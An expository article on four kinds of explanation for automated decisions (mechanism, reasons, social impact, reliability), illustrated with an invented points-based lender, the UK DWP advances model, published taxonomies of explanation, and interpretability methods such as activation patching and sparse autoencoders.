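# Four types of explanation for automated decisions: mechanism, reasons, social impact and reliability

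## What can be explained about an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or recommends one to a human who decides. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, welfare agencies to select claims for checking, and employers to sort job applicants. People who lose out usually ask for an explanation. They may want to know how the system works, why their own case came out as it did, how the system affects people like them, or whether it is reliable. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

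The simplest automated decision systems are points tables, which add or subtract points for each item on a form. Statistical models work out the points from past cases. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers ("weights") adjusted during training. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and it can summarise a file or draft a recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, covers this whole range, from fixed rules to generative AI. The directive applies when software replaces or assists human judgment. It therefore doesn't cover a program that applies a legal minimum age of 18, which takes no judgment, but it does cover one that gives an officer a score or a summary of a client's file, even if the officer makes the final decision.

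*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 54% of responding financial firms had reached at least the pilot stage with AI for modelling credit risk. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the models mostly advise a human, though banks often automate small retail loans, and that none of the 13 used generative AI to score credit. According to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), these banks rely mainly on models built from decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, and keep neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. The workshop findings come from a small sample of banks describing their own practices.

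Welfare agencies use automation to decide on claims and to choose which ones to check. In 2020 South Africa introduced an automated system to vet applicants for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court later found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and as of August 2026 the government's appeal had not yet been heard, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In medicine, software checks X-rays and eye scans for signs of disease. Some American courts consult risk scores when deciding on pre-trial detention or sentences.

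It can be hard to tell whether a system advises or decides. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many probably rely on solely automated decisions at some point in hiring. They use software to score CVs, games and interview transcripts, typically before any human has met the candidate. Some may class a tool as "decision support" when it makes the decision itself, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, and the problem is most visible when candidates are rejected. A company with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs has little time to reconsider the people its software ranked low.

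### One refusal, four explanations

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 20 + income in thousands − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The system's features, or inputs, are income, missed payments and years at address. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand, one missed payment and 3 years at her address. Her score is 20 + 40 − 15 + 6 = 51, so the lender refuses her. Published schemes sort explanations in various ways. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) lists six types, but four cover what people might want to know about this refusal.

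A mechanism explanation describes how the system turns inputs into outputs. Here it consists of the formula and the threshold, and it is complete because anyone can use them to calculate by hand every decision the lender has made.

A reason explanation explains why a decision came out as it did, in terms the person concerned can understand and use. The applicant fell 9 points short. With an income of 49 she would have scored 60 and passed, and with no missed payment she would have scored 66. These are counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Among other possible changes, she would also have passed with eight years at her address, or with an income of 43 and six years there. Somebody has to choose which explanations to give her, and the right choice depends on what she wants to do. If she can raise her income, the explanation about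 income gives her recourse, the ability to obtain a better decision in future. She cannot undo a missed payment, but if the lender's record of it is wrong, she has grounds to contest the refusal.

An impact explanation describes what the system does to individuals, groups and society. For this applicant, the impact is that she goes without the loan or borrows elsewhere on worse terms. Describing the impact on groups requires counting decisions. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 60% in group A and 42% in group B, a ratio of 0.70. One common yardstick for such gaps is the four-fifths rule. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions applies it in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of one of its own systems, and treats any ratio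 outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. By that standard the lender's ratio would be notable, which is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish unfair treatment. The formula contains no feature for group membership, so the gap must come from differences in income, payment history and length of residence between the two sets of applicants.

A reliability explanation describes how accurate and robust the system is, and where it fails. The lender expected one in ten of its borrowers with scores from 60 to 69 to default. It approved 200 such borrowers and expected 20 to default, but 36 (18%) did. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the score is badly calibrated in this band. Bad luck is an unlikely cause. If each borrower had an independent 10% risk, the number of defaults would fall between 12 and 28 about nineteen times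 in twenty, and would reach 36 less than once in a thousand. But defaults cluster when the economy worsens, so the lender should check whether other lenders saw the same rise before it rewrites the formula.

### Knowing one without the others

This lender's formula is fully public, but it contains no information about the 36 defaults. It turns three features into a score, and it doesn't include the link between a score of 60 and a 10% chance of default. The lender inferred that link from the behaviour of earlier borrowers, and could discover that it no longer held only by waiting and counting new defaults. The formula doesn't contain the selection rates either. If the lender used it in two towns, the ratio of those rates could easily be 0.70 in one and 0.95 in the other, because different people apply.

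A person can also have any one of the other three kinds of knowledge without the rest. An applicant with access to an online eligibility form could enter higher and higher incomes until the answer changed at 49, which would give her a usable reason without her having seen the formula. A journalist who obtained the approval counts would know the ratio of 0.70 without knowing which feature produces it. An investor reading the default figures would learn that the score fails between 60 and 69 without knowing what the application form asks.

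Mechanism and reasons are the closest pair. With a formula this short, anyone who has the applicant's file can get from one to the other by subtraction, but this doesn't work for a large model. Sheh and Monteath (2018) observe in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could print every weight and intermediate value of a neural network. The printout would in a sense be an account of the decision taken from the decision process itself, but nobody could understand it.

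The DWP system is nearly the opposite of the invented lender. People who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Staff review the high-risk requests and decide whether to pay. In its public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the model's architecture and the data behind it under freedom of information law. To guard against bias, the department does not show staff the risk rating or tell them that the referral came from the model, so they have no reason from the model to pass on to the claimant.

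The department publishes much more about the model's results. Staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among requests the model rated high-risk as in a random sample. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals proved correct about equally often in both groups (a ratio of 0.97). The disparities by age were larger. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The DWP said it would retrain the model. A referral counts as "correct" here if a member of staff refused the payment, so any mistakes staff make affect the figures. With that caveat, an outsider can know roughly how well this model performs and which groups it burdens most, while knowing almost nothing about how it works.

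### Error rates and base rates

The terms for how often a system is wrong are easy to mix up. For the lender, the predicted outcome is default, and refusing an applicant counts as flagging them as a likely defaulter. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags, which here means the fraction of applicants who would have repaid that the lender refuses. The false negative rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system misses, which here means the fraction of applicants who would have defaulted that the lender approves. The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group.

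Suppose that, as an experiment, the lender lent to all 1,000 applicants in group A, including the 400 it would normally refuse, and that 200 of the 1,000 defaulted, a base rate of 20%. Suppose 120 of the defaulters were among the 400. The other 280 people in the 400 repaid, so the false positive rate is 280 out of 800 repayers, or 35%. The remaining 80 defaulters had passing scores, so the false negative rate is 80 out of 200 defaulters, or 40%.

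The share of refusals that were right is 120 out of 400, or 30%, which is different from both error rates. The DWP's figures for correct referrals measure this kind of share. If referrals are about equally often correct for both nationality groups, but the model refers one group 2.27 times as often, then it also sends staff more than twice as many legitimate requests per thousand from that group. The burden on honest claimants can therefore be quite unequal even when the share of correct referrals is the same.

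Lenders rarely run the experiment, and a refused applicant can neither repay nor default, so the lender cannot tell which refusals were false positives. The 36 defaults include the borrowers it should not have approved, but the lender cannot calculate a false negative rate from them without knowing how many of the people it refused would also have defaulted. The DWP partly avoids this problem by sending staff a random sample of the requests that its model rated low-risk.

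### One decision or the whole system

Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses the standard terms "local" for explanations of a single output and "global" for explanations of the model as a whole. "You scored 51 and needed 60" is a local explanation, and the formula is a global one. Naming a single critical feature value can be enough to explain one output, but a person can realistically grasp a whole model only if it has few features and few interactions between them. Selection rates and default counts describe many decisions at once, so an applicant in group B who learns of the 0.70 ratio learns something about the lender but not whether her own refusal was a mistake.

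The source of an explanation also matters. People can read some models directly, such as the points formula. Others require a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Some methods give each feature an attribution score, which measures how much that feature moved one output relative to a chosen baseline. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Mittelstadt recommends treating such an imitation as a tool for deriving explanations, and notes that a local imitation is accurate only for a particular slice of the original model.

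Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network and used the old formula as an approximate guide to explain the network's decisions. The two might agree on 95 applicants in 100, and the woman with the score of 51 might be one of the other five. The lender tells her that an income of 49 would have been enough, but when she returns a year later with that income, it refuses her again. The explanation lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. She could not have noticed this beforehand, and Sheh and Monteath warn that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell an after-the-fact rationalisation from an account drawn from the decision process.

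### Who is asking

Mittelstadt describes a view in the philosophy of science that a good explanation has to fit the needs, interests and expertise of the person who asks for it. The refused applicant mostly needs reasons. A caseworker who receives the system's recommendation has to know when to overrule it, and the default figures for scores of 60 to 69 are more useful for that than the formula. A developer looking for the fault behind those figures needs the formula and the data that produced it. An auditor, who examines the system from outside, wants selection rates and error rates by group. A regulator may want any of these, because it has to check many firms against the same rules and in some places enforce a legal right to an explanation.

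These people often misunderstand one another. The ECB found that its 13 banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice, and at some of them the "human in the loop" only explained credit decisions to customers who asked.

In a similar exchange in the British parliament in October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. He was asking about reliability and impact. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Its reply describes where the software is used in the process, and is narrower than it may sound, because the advances model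 does refer requests to staff for checking. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to pick existing claims for review, and had again said that staff would make all the decisions.

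## How explanations have been classified, and on what grounds

Philosophers, regulators and computer scientists have all classified explanations of automated decisions, but their lists rarely match. This is mostly because they sorted on different grounds, such as what a person could change, what people want to know, or what the law requires. Nearly all of this work is conceptual argument, which can show that two explanations answer different questions but not which of them helps anyone in practice.

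### Sorting by what one could change

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) classifies explanations along two axes. One runs from the mechanistic (the workings of the model) to the social (the people and institutions around it), and the other from the particular to the general. A diagnostic explanation (mechanistic and particular) identifies what in the model contributed to one output. An explication explanation (social and particular) makes an output understandable to its recipient. An expectation explanation (mechanistic and general) describes regularities in the model's behaviour, so that people know what to expect of it. A role explanation (social and general) places the model in its setting and tries to justify using it there.

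This division is based on work in the philosophy of science. Woodward holds that X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or the probabilities of its values, so a good explanation identifies something one could intervene on. Craver adds that the relevant causes are the ones that make a difference to the contrast someone is asking about. A person who asks why a model classifies images as it does may want to know which parts of a picture would change the label, or how the model would behave with different data. Both answers can be correct, and they lead to different interventions.

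If the loan applicant who scored 51 wants the refusal reversed, it helps her to know that a missed payment took 15 points off her score and that she would have passed with 66 without it. This is a diagnostic explanation, and the thing to change is an entry in her file. If she can't make sense of the sheet of weights the lender sent her, the thing to change is the letter. An explication explanation would give her the size of her shortfall, 9 points, and ways she might make it up. A consumer group might care more about how the formula treats everybody, and an expectation explanation for them would be that an extra thousand of income always adds exactly one point, whatever else is on the form. A role explanation would address whether a formula should refuse anyone before a loan officer has read the file, and the remedy would be a new procedure.

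Yao argues that each type needs its own test because the types aim at different changes. An explication explanation succeeds if the listener understands better, whether or not it is true. Teachers start with Newtonian physics for this reason, although it is only an approximation.

The types still depend on one another. An explication explanation needs support from a diagnostic one, or the person may be given an understandable account of something the model didn't do. A model with provable general properties still needs diagnostic checks to confirm that it is working properly, and those properties alone don't make its outputs understandable. A role explanation may need both understandable outputs and predictable behaviour, and can fail even when it has them. Yao compares this to a wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber was a doctor tells us she was entitled to prescribe, but someone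 still has to find out whether she misjudged the case or her instruments failed.

Yao also suggests calling methods that only look inside a model "AI model diagnostics". By comparison, air crash investigators start with the flight recorder, but their report also covers the crew, the maintenance and the operating rules, and recommends ways to prevent future crashes.

The scheme's expectation type includes both models simple enough to read and evidence of robustness. These should be separate, since the lender's formula is readable but contains no information about defaults. Yao's ground for the division also works less well for figures such as the 36 defaults among borrowers who scored 60 to 69. They show that something may need changing, but not whether the lender should raise the threshold to 70, alter the weights or wait for the economy to recover.

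### Six types for organisations that must explain themselves

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published their guidance in May 2020, according to the workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI*. They wanted to help organisations justify results to the people affected. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* splits each of its six types of explanation into a process part, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome part, about a particular decision.

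A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible language. Its process part covers how the organisation made sure it could extract these reasons and deliver them. Its outcome part covers how the model's variables and rules turned inputs into the output, what this means in everyday terms, and how a statistical result applies to the person affected. People can use a rationale explanation to challenge the decision or to change their behaviour and do better next time.

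A responsibility explanation identifies who built and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. The ICO concedes that this type is, strictly speaking, all process, but it puts the instructions for requesting a review under outcome. A data explanation covers the sources and quality of the training data under process, and the data about the person under outcome. The applicant would need the outcome part to discover that the lender had mistakenly recorded a missed payment.

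Fairness explanations describe the steps taken against bias, the results of testing, and how the system treated people similar to the individual. The lender might report whether an applicant with the same file but a different ethnicity would have received the same answer. Safety and performance explanations cover accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. An organisation usually can't guarantee that one decision was accurate, so to explain the outcome it offers assurance that the system was running properly at the time, along with its test results and their uncertainty. Impact explanations describe how the organisation considered the system's effects and plans to monitor them, and what the possible decisions would mean for the individual. The ICO thinks they often work best before the decision, when a person can still choose whether to take part.

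The definitions of fairness, safety and impact explanations all centre on "steps taken". Under the detailed guidance, fairness and safety explanations should also include test results. An impact explanation should mainly provide evidence of forethought, so a lender could give one that is complete under this guidance without measuring what happened to any applicant. The approval rates of 60% and 42% would come under fairness.

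### Schemes built on other grounds

Lawyers and computer scientists in the PLEAD project (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions) started from the obligations an organisation has to meet. They worked from two cases, credit scoring and the allocation of school places in the UK. *A taxonomy of explanations to support Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) describes any explanation along nine dimensions: where the requirement comes from, whether the explanation comes before or after the event, whether someone must ask for it, what triggers it, what it contains, whether it fits one case or many, its goal, its audience, and whether it is mandatory.

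The goal dimension comes closest to a list of types. Eleven of its goals concern understanding, such as transparency, accuracy and consequences, and 12 concern action, such as contesting a decision, correcting data or changing one's behaviour. The content dimension also separates what an organisation may disclose from what it keeps confidential. In the paper's example, a lender can tell an applicant that it refused her because of a low credit score while keeping secret the weights that produced the score, so she gets a reason of sorts but not the mechanism.

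The Explanation Ontology is a vocabulary that software can read, with rules about how its terms relate. The first version, in *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020), had nine types of explanation drawn from the literature: case-based, contextual, contrastive, counterfactual, everyday, scientific, simulation-based, statistical and trace-based. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes an expanded version with fifteen. The six additions have the same names as the ICO's types, though Chari credits them to a paper by Zhou and colleagues.

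The ontology classifies explanations by the user's question and by what an answer must contain. The question "What steps were taken by the system?" calls for a trace-based explanation, which requires a record of those steps. A counterfactual explanation requires a different set of inputs and the recommendation that would have followed. Software can therefore label an explanation by checking that it has the required parts, without checking whether they are true. An impact explanation needs only a recommendation with a "statement of consequence" attached, and a false statement would presumably qualify. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that uses the ontology and generates five of the fifteen types: case-based, contrastive, counterfactual, data and rationale. None of these is about impact or performance.

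*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out requirements that explanations should meet. The first principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, "meaningful", is that the intended audience should be able to understand the explanations. The third, "explanation accuracy", is that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in conditions it was designed for and when its confidence is high enough. For example, a bird-species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

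Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was right. A lender can explain a decision truthfully or falsely whether or not the decision was good. The principles that an explanation should be meaningful and accurate can also conflict, since a full account may be useless to a layperson and a short one leaves things out.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, traces an algorithm's output back through the stages that produced it. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Three kinds of explanation concern the system's design: the mathematics it uses and what it optimises, the choice of features that represent a person, and the training data. Three more connect Nora's features to the result through correlation, causes and counterfactuals, or comparison with a similar candidate.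 Training the system only on applicants under 24 would have produced a different model, so on this view the training data partly explains Nora's rejection even though she isn't in it.

Kasirzadeh then asks what values each explanation presupposes and who needs it. The explanation that Nora lost points for being a woman may be true, and she may understand it, but it isn't acceptable if the system should not have used gender.

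The table shows the closest matches between these schemes and the four types.

| Scheme | Mechanism | Reasons | Social impact | Reliability | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | Diagnostic; expectation (readable models) | Explication | Role; expectation (biased outputs) | Expectation (robustness) | Human oversight and regulation, which come under role |
| ICO and Turing | Rationale (technical part) | Rationale (plain-language part) | Fairness; impact | Safety and performance | Responsibility; data |
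| Tsakalakis and colleagues | Transparency goal | Goals of contesting a decision and modifying behaviour | Consequences and fairness goals | Accuracy goal | The eight other dimensions |
| Chari | Trace-based; rationale (in part) | Rationale; contrastive; counterfactual; everyday; case-based | Fairness; impact | Safety and performance | Responsibility; data; contextual; scientific; statistical; simulation-based |
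| Phillips and colleagues | Explanation accuracy | Meaningful; explanation accuracy | None | Knowledge limits | The general duty to supply an explanation |
| Kasirzadeh | Mathematical; representational; training data | Correlational; causal; example-based | No type, but enters through values | No type, but enters through values | Stakeholders |

The ICO's rationale type mixes mechanism with reasons. This hardly matters for the points formula, but a lender with a neural network might document every layer and still have no reasons to give the applicant. It might also send her a clear letter that misdescribes the network. Putting both under a single heading makes it easy to present one as the other. The Explanation Ontology also mixes them, since its rationale type requires both a trace of the system's steps and an explanation of the individual output.

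Data fits badly into the four types because it belongs to several of them. The applicant's recorded missed payment is part of the reason for her refusal. The past cases from which a developer derived the weights are part of the mechanism's history, as in Kasirzadeh's scheme, and whether those cases resemble today's applicants bears on reliability. Responsibility fits badly because the name of the person who can review a refusal doesn't describe how the formula works, how well it works or what it does to people. The applicant still needs that name, because without someone to contact she can't act on anything else she has learned.

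### Explanation or justification?

Several of these schemes have no type for impact or reliability, and there is an argument for leaving them out. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) adopts the common philosophical view that one can at least partly explain an event by naming a factor without which it would not have happened. The applicant's missed payment is such a factor. The approval ratio of 0.70 is not, because she would have scored 51 even if both groups had been approved at the same rate. Nor are the 36 defaults, since the lender would still have refused her if all of those borrowers had repaid.

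So impact and reliability figures don't explain why she was refused, but they may explain other things. For example, the lender presumably adopted its formula because it trusted its forecast of defaults. If the forecast had been correct, it would also have helped to justify that choice. The ratio of 0.70 itself needs explaining.

Some schemes deliberately count justification as explanation. Yao defines role explanations in terms of justification, and the ICO starts from a dictionary definition of explanation that covers any details or reasons that make something clear. NIST, by contrast, lists explainability separately from accuracy, reliability and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Either usage works as long as nobody who asks about her own case is given a justification of the system instead. The harder dispute is whether such a justification is sometimes an adequate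 answer.

### Can a good record replace reasons?

As Taylor summarises him, Alex London argued in 2019 that it would be misguided to demand an explanation for every automated clinical decision, because many clinical recommendations have strong evidence behind them but no good explanation. This was already true before automation.

The argument applies only partly to lending. A doctor and a patient generally want the same result, and a clinical trial can compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. A lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. A low default rate among them doesn't help the 280 people in group A whom the invented lender would normally refuse although they would repay, and it doesn't show that those people exist.

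Taylor reaches a conclusion similar to London's by a different argument. She asks why people want explanations and finds that they want transparency, mainly to check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and spot wider social harm. For some of these purposes, naming a factor that made a difference isn't enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. The bank may count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with being rich, which is arguably a less fair basis. To tell which basis the bank used, one needs to know why it chose that factor.

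Taylor sees several problems with the demand for explanation. It may be impossible to extract the decisive factors from a complex model. Software has no motives, so it may make no sense to ask for its reasons. The company using it may have reasons but usually doesn't disclose them. A right to such explanations would also require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of actuaries and bank managers. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, she considers that sufficient grounds for objection, whatever the cause.

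The opposing view is that people are owed reasons because they need them to run their own lives. Taylor cites Kate Vredenburgh's 2021 work among the discussions that connect a right to explanation with autonomy, and she accepts the connection. Her own proposal is weakest on this point. Outcome figures can expose unfairness and social harm, but the applicant could not learn from them that an income of 49 would have been enough. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the various purposes of explanation.

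Taylor's objection about motives also applies less widely than it seems to, because by a reason explanation she means an account of an agent's own motives. The applicant can use "49 would have been enough" without assuming that the formula has motives. If the applicant asks why a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points and not 5, she is asking the lender, which has motives and could disclose them. Taylor accepts that if a secretive company became more open, it would be reasonable to ask for its reasons. Her objection that the factors may be impossible to extract still holds for complex models.

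### Reasons for the person who decides

The person who makes a decision on a system's advice may need reasons, as well as the person affected by it. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the decision-maker often needs them to be morally responsible for the decision. The paper relies on a standard condition from moral philosophy, that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. For example, a woman who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not directly for the death.

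In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, rejects a Black applicant, April, because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't. He knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so it may be that nobody is responsible for the discrimination. If the system had shown him that it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he could at least have become suspicious.

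In a second version, Herbert ranks April among the top three candidates, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, and any decision he makes is arbitrary.

Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert could sometimes follow whichever of them has the better record. But they argue that the two records may be equally good, and that it is hard to establish a record at all for a task such as finding the best applicant. Their argument also applies to lending, because a loan officer considering whether to overrule a refusal has no record of refused applicants to consult.

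The paper limits its argument to moral responsibility, excluding legal liability, and allows exceptions where the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time to explain, as in an emergency in a self-driving car. It also acknowledges that the argument assumes the explanation is accurate and that Herbert will notice the clues in it, which philosophy can't establish. Still, the argument identifies a drawback of designs like the DWP's advances model. Staff who don't know that a model referred a request can answer for their own decision to refuse payment, but hardly for the selection of that claimant for a check.

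### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and three co-authors asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether there is a double standard in demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli classes both humans and deep neural networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow step by step. People nevertheless accept explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, without asking about the state of the person's neurons. For example, they accept that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed that the offender was remorseful and wanted him to rehabilitate.

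Zerilli thinks the same sort of explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified. It should have the form of a belief and a goal, or something close, and track what the system does. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. For the loan applicant, the explanation might be that the system aims to avoid defaults and treats a missed payment as a sign of one. Such an explanation needn't be complete or describe the actual computation.

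Much depends on whether an explanation matches the system that made the decision. If a lender replaces its formula with a neural network, an explanation drawn from the old formula could have the right form and still mislead any applicant whom the network scored differently.

Others defend the double standard. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Taylor also cites Seth Lazar, who argues that automated decisions intensify existing political power, so the people who authorise that power must be able to see that its use is legitimate. Unlike a human decision-maker, software also can't take the blame for a bad decision.

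The difficulty of checking a decision matters too, and human decisions are sometimes harder to check. Kasirzadeh recounts how a Rhode Island judge dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old who was driving his sick son to the doctor, because he was "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network could learn to apply this humane reason, but it would also be very hard to check whether the judge applied it equally to the next hundred drivers. The lender can run its formula again in moments, with an income of 49 or on all 2,000 applicants from both groups. It seems fair to ask more of a machine when the answer is this easy to get. A complete and intelligible account of a large neural network is much harder to obtain, so Zerilli's comparison with people has more force in that case.

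## Mechanism: experiments that look inside the model

Some models need no experiments because people can read how they work. A reader can use the lender's points formula to predict any applicant's score. An additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but a contribution can follow a curve. For example, each year at an address might add 2 points up to the tenth year and nothing afterwards. The reader needs a chart for each feature, but can still work out how changing one feature will affect the score without looking at the others.

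A decision tree doesn't allow this. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, approves everyone else who earns at least 45 thousand, and approves people who earn less only if they have lived at their address for eight years. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, one missed payment and three years at her address would still be refused if her income rose to 44 thousand, but would be approved at 45 thousand. Someone with two missed payments would be refused at any income. A tree with three questions is easy to follow, but the tree-based models that banks favour often combine hundreds of trees, which is more than anyone can keep in mind.

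Even a readable model can leave out which features tend to change together. Under the points formula, the applicant would pass with an income of 49. But if she gets that income by taking a job in another town, her years at her address drop from three to zero. The formula then correctly scores her new file at 20 + 49 − 15 + 0 = 54.

People can't tell what a neural network computes just by reading its weights, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability run experiments on networks to find out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a satisfactory mechanistic explanation has to identify both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step happens.

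### Copying one number between two runs

The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is a number that an internal part of the network produces while it processes an input. For example, the lender might have a tiny network that gives the same scores as its formula. The network has two internal units. Unit A computes income minus 15 times the number of missed payments, and unit B computes twice the years at address. The output is 20 + A + B. A researcher who doesn't know this wants to find out where the network handles missed payments.

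She takes two inputs, the applicant's real file and the same file without the missed payment. For the clean file, A is 40 and B is 6, so the output is 66. For the real file, A is 25 and B is 6, so the output is 51. She then runs the real file again, but overwrites A with the 40 from the clean run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The output rises from 51 to 66, the same as for the clean file. When she copies B across instead, the output stays at 51. The penalty for a missed payment therefore passes through A and not through B.

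She now knows where the effect is, but not what A represents. If she labelled it "payment history", she would be wrong, because A also contains income. To discover that, she would have to patch between two files that differ only in income.

The same procedure works on language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods, uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researcher copies in activations from a run on a different version of the sentence and measures how far the model's preference shifts from one answer to the other. The parts and connections that matter most for a task form what researchers call a circuit.

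In a related experiment, ablation, the researcher disables a part and observes what goes wrong. She has to put some number in its place, and her choice can change the result. If she sets A to zero for the applicant, the output is 20 + 0 + 6 = 26. If she uses the average of A over all applicants, and that average is 35, the output is 61 and the network approves the loan. A would be zero for someone with no income and no missed payments, so zero isn't a neutral value here. Mueller and colleagues note that several researchers prefer to copy values from another real input, because the part then only takes values that it would produce.

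### Looking for readable parts

Unit A mixes income and missed payments. Its value of 25 isn't enough to separate them, because an applicant with an income of 25 and no missed payments would produce the same value. Units in real networks often seem to mix features too. For example, a well-known unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But a layer of a real network has thousands of units, and the pattern across all of them may contain enough information to separate the concepts.

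A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns in the model's activations. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from that combination as closely as possible. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it. They hope that each pattern will stand for one concept, such as a missed payment, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few patterns.

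In 2025 Anthropic used similar learned features to draw attribution graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. For one prompt at a time, they then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the output. These graphs mostly concern internal parts, whereas other methods give attribution scores to inputs such as income. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This check on the original model was important because the graph describes the replacement. The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

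A newer method translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. An auditor could presumably use this to check whether a hiring model has inferred an applicant's gender from a CV. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers corroborated their findings with other methods. A model may also have inferred an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. To find out whether it used the gender, the auditor would have to change the activation and see whether the decision changes.

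### Tests for a proposed mechanism

A proposed circuit should be faithful, which means that it behaves like the whole model when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues define this as a ratio:

Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model separates two answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose a lender's network scores the applicant's clean file 15 points higher than her real one, the fully ablated network scores them equally, and the circuit alone scores the clean file 12 points higher. The circuit's faithfulness is then 12/15, or 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally narrow the gap.

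A circuit should also be complete. Suppose a network has a main component that subtracts 15 points for a missed payment and a backup that becomes active only when the main one fails. A circuit with only the main component would be perfectly faithful in normal use. But if a researcher disabled that component in both the circuit and the full model, the full model would still subtract the 15 points and the circuit would not. Finally, a circuit should be minimal, with no unnecessary parts, because otherwise the whole network would qualify as a faithful and complete circuit without explaining anything.

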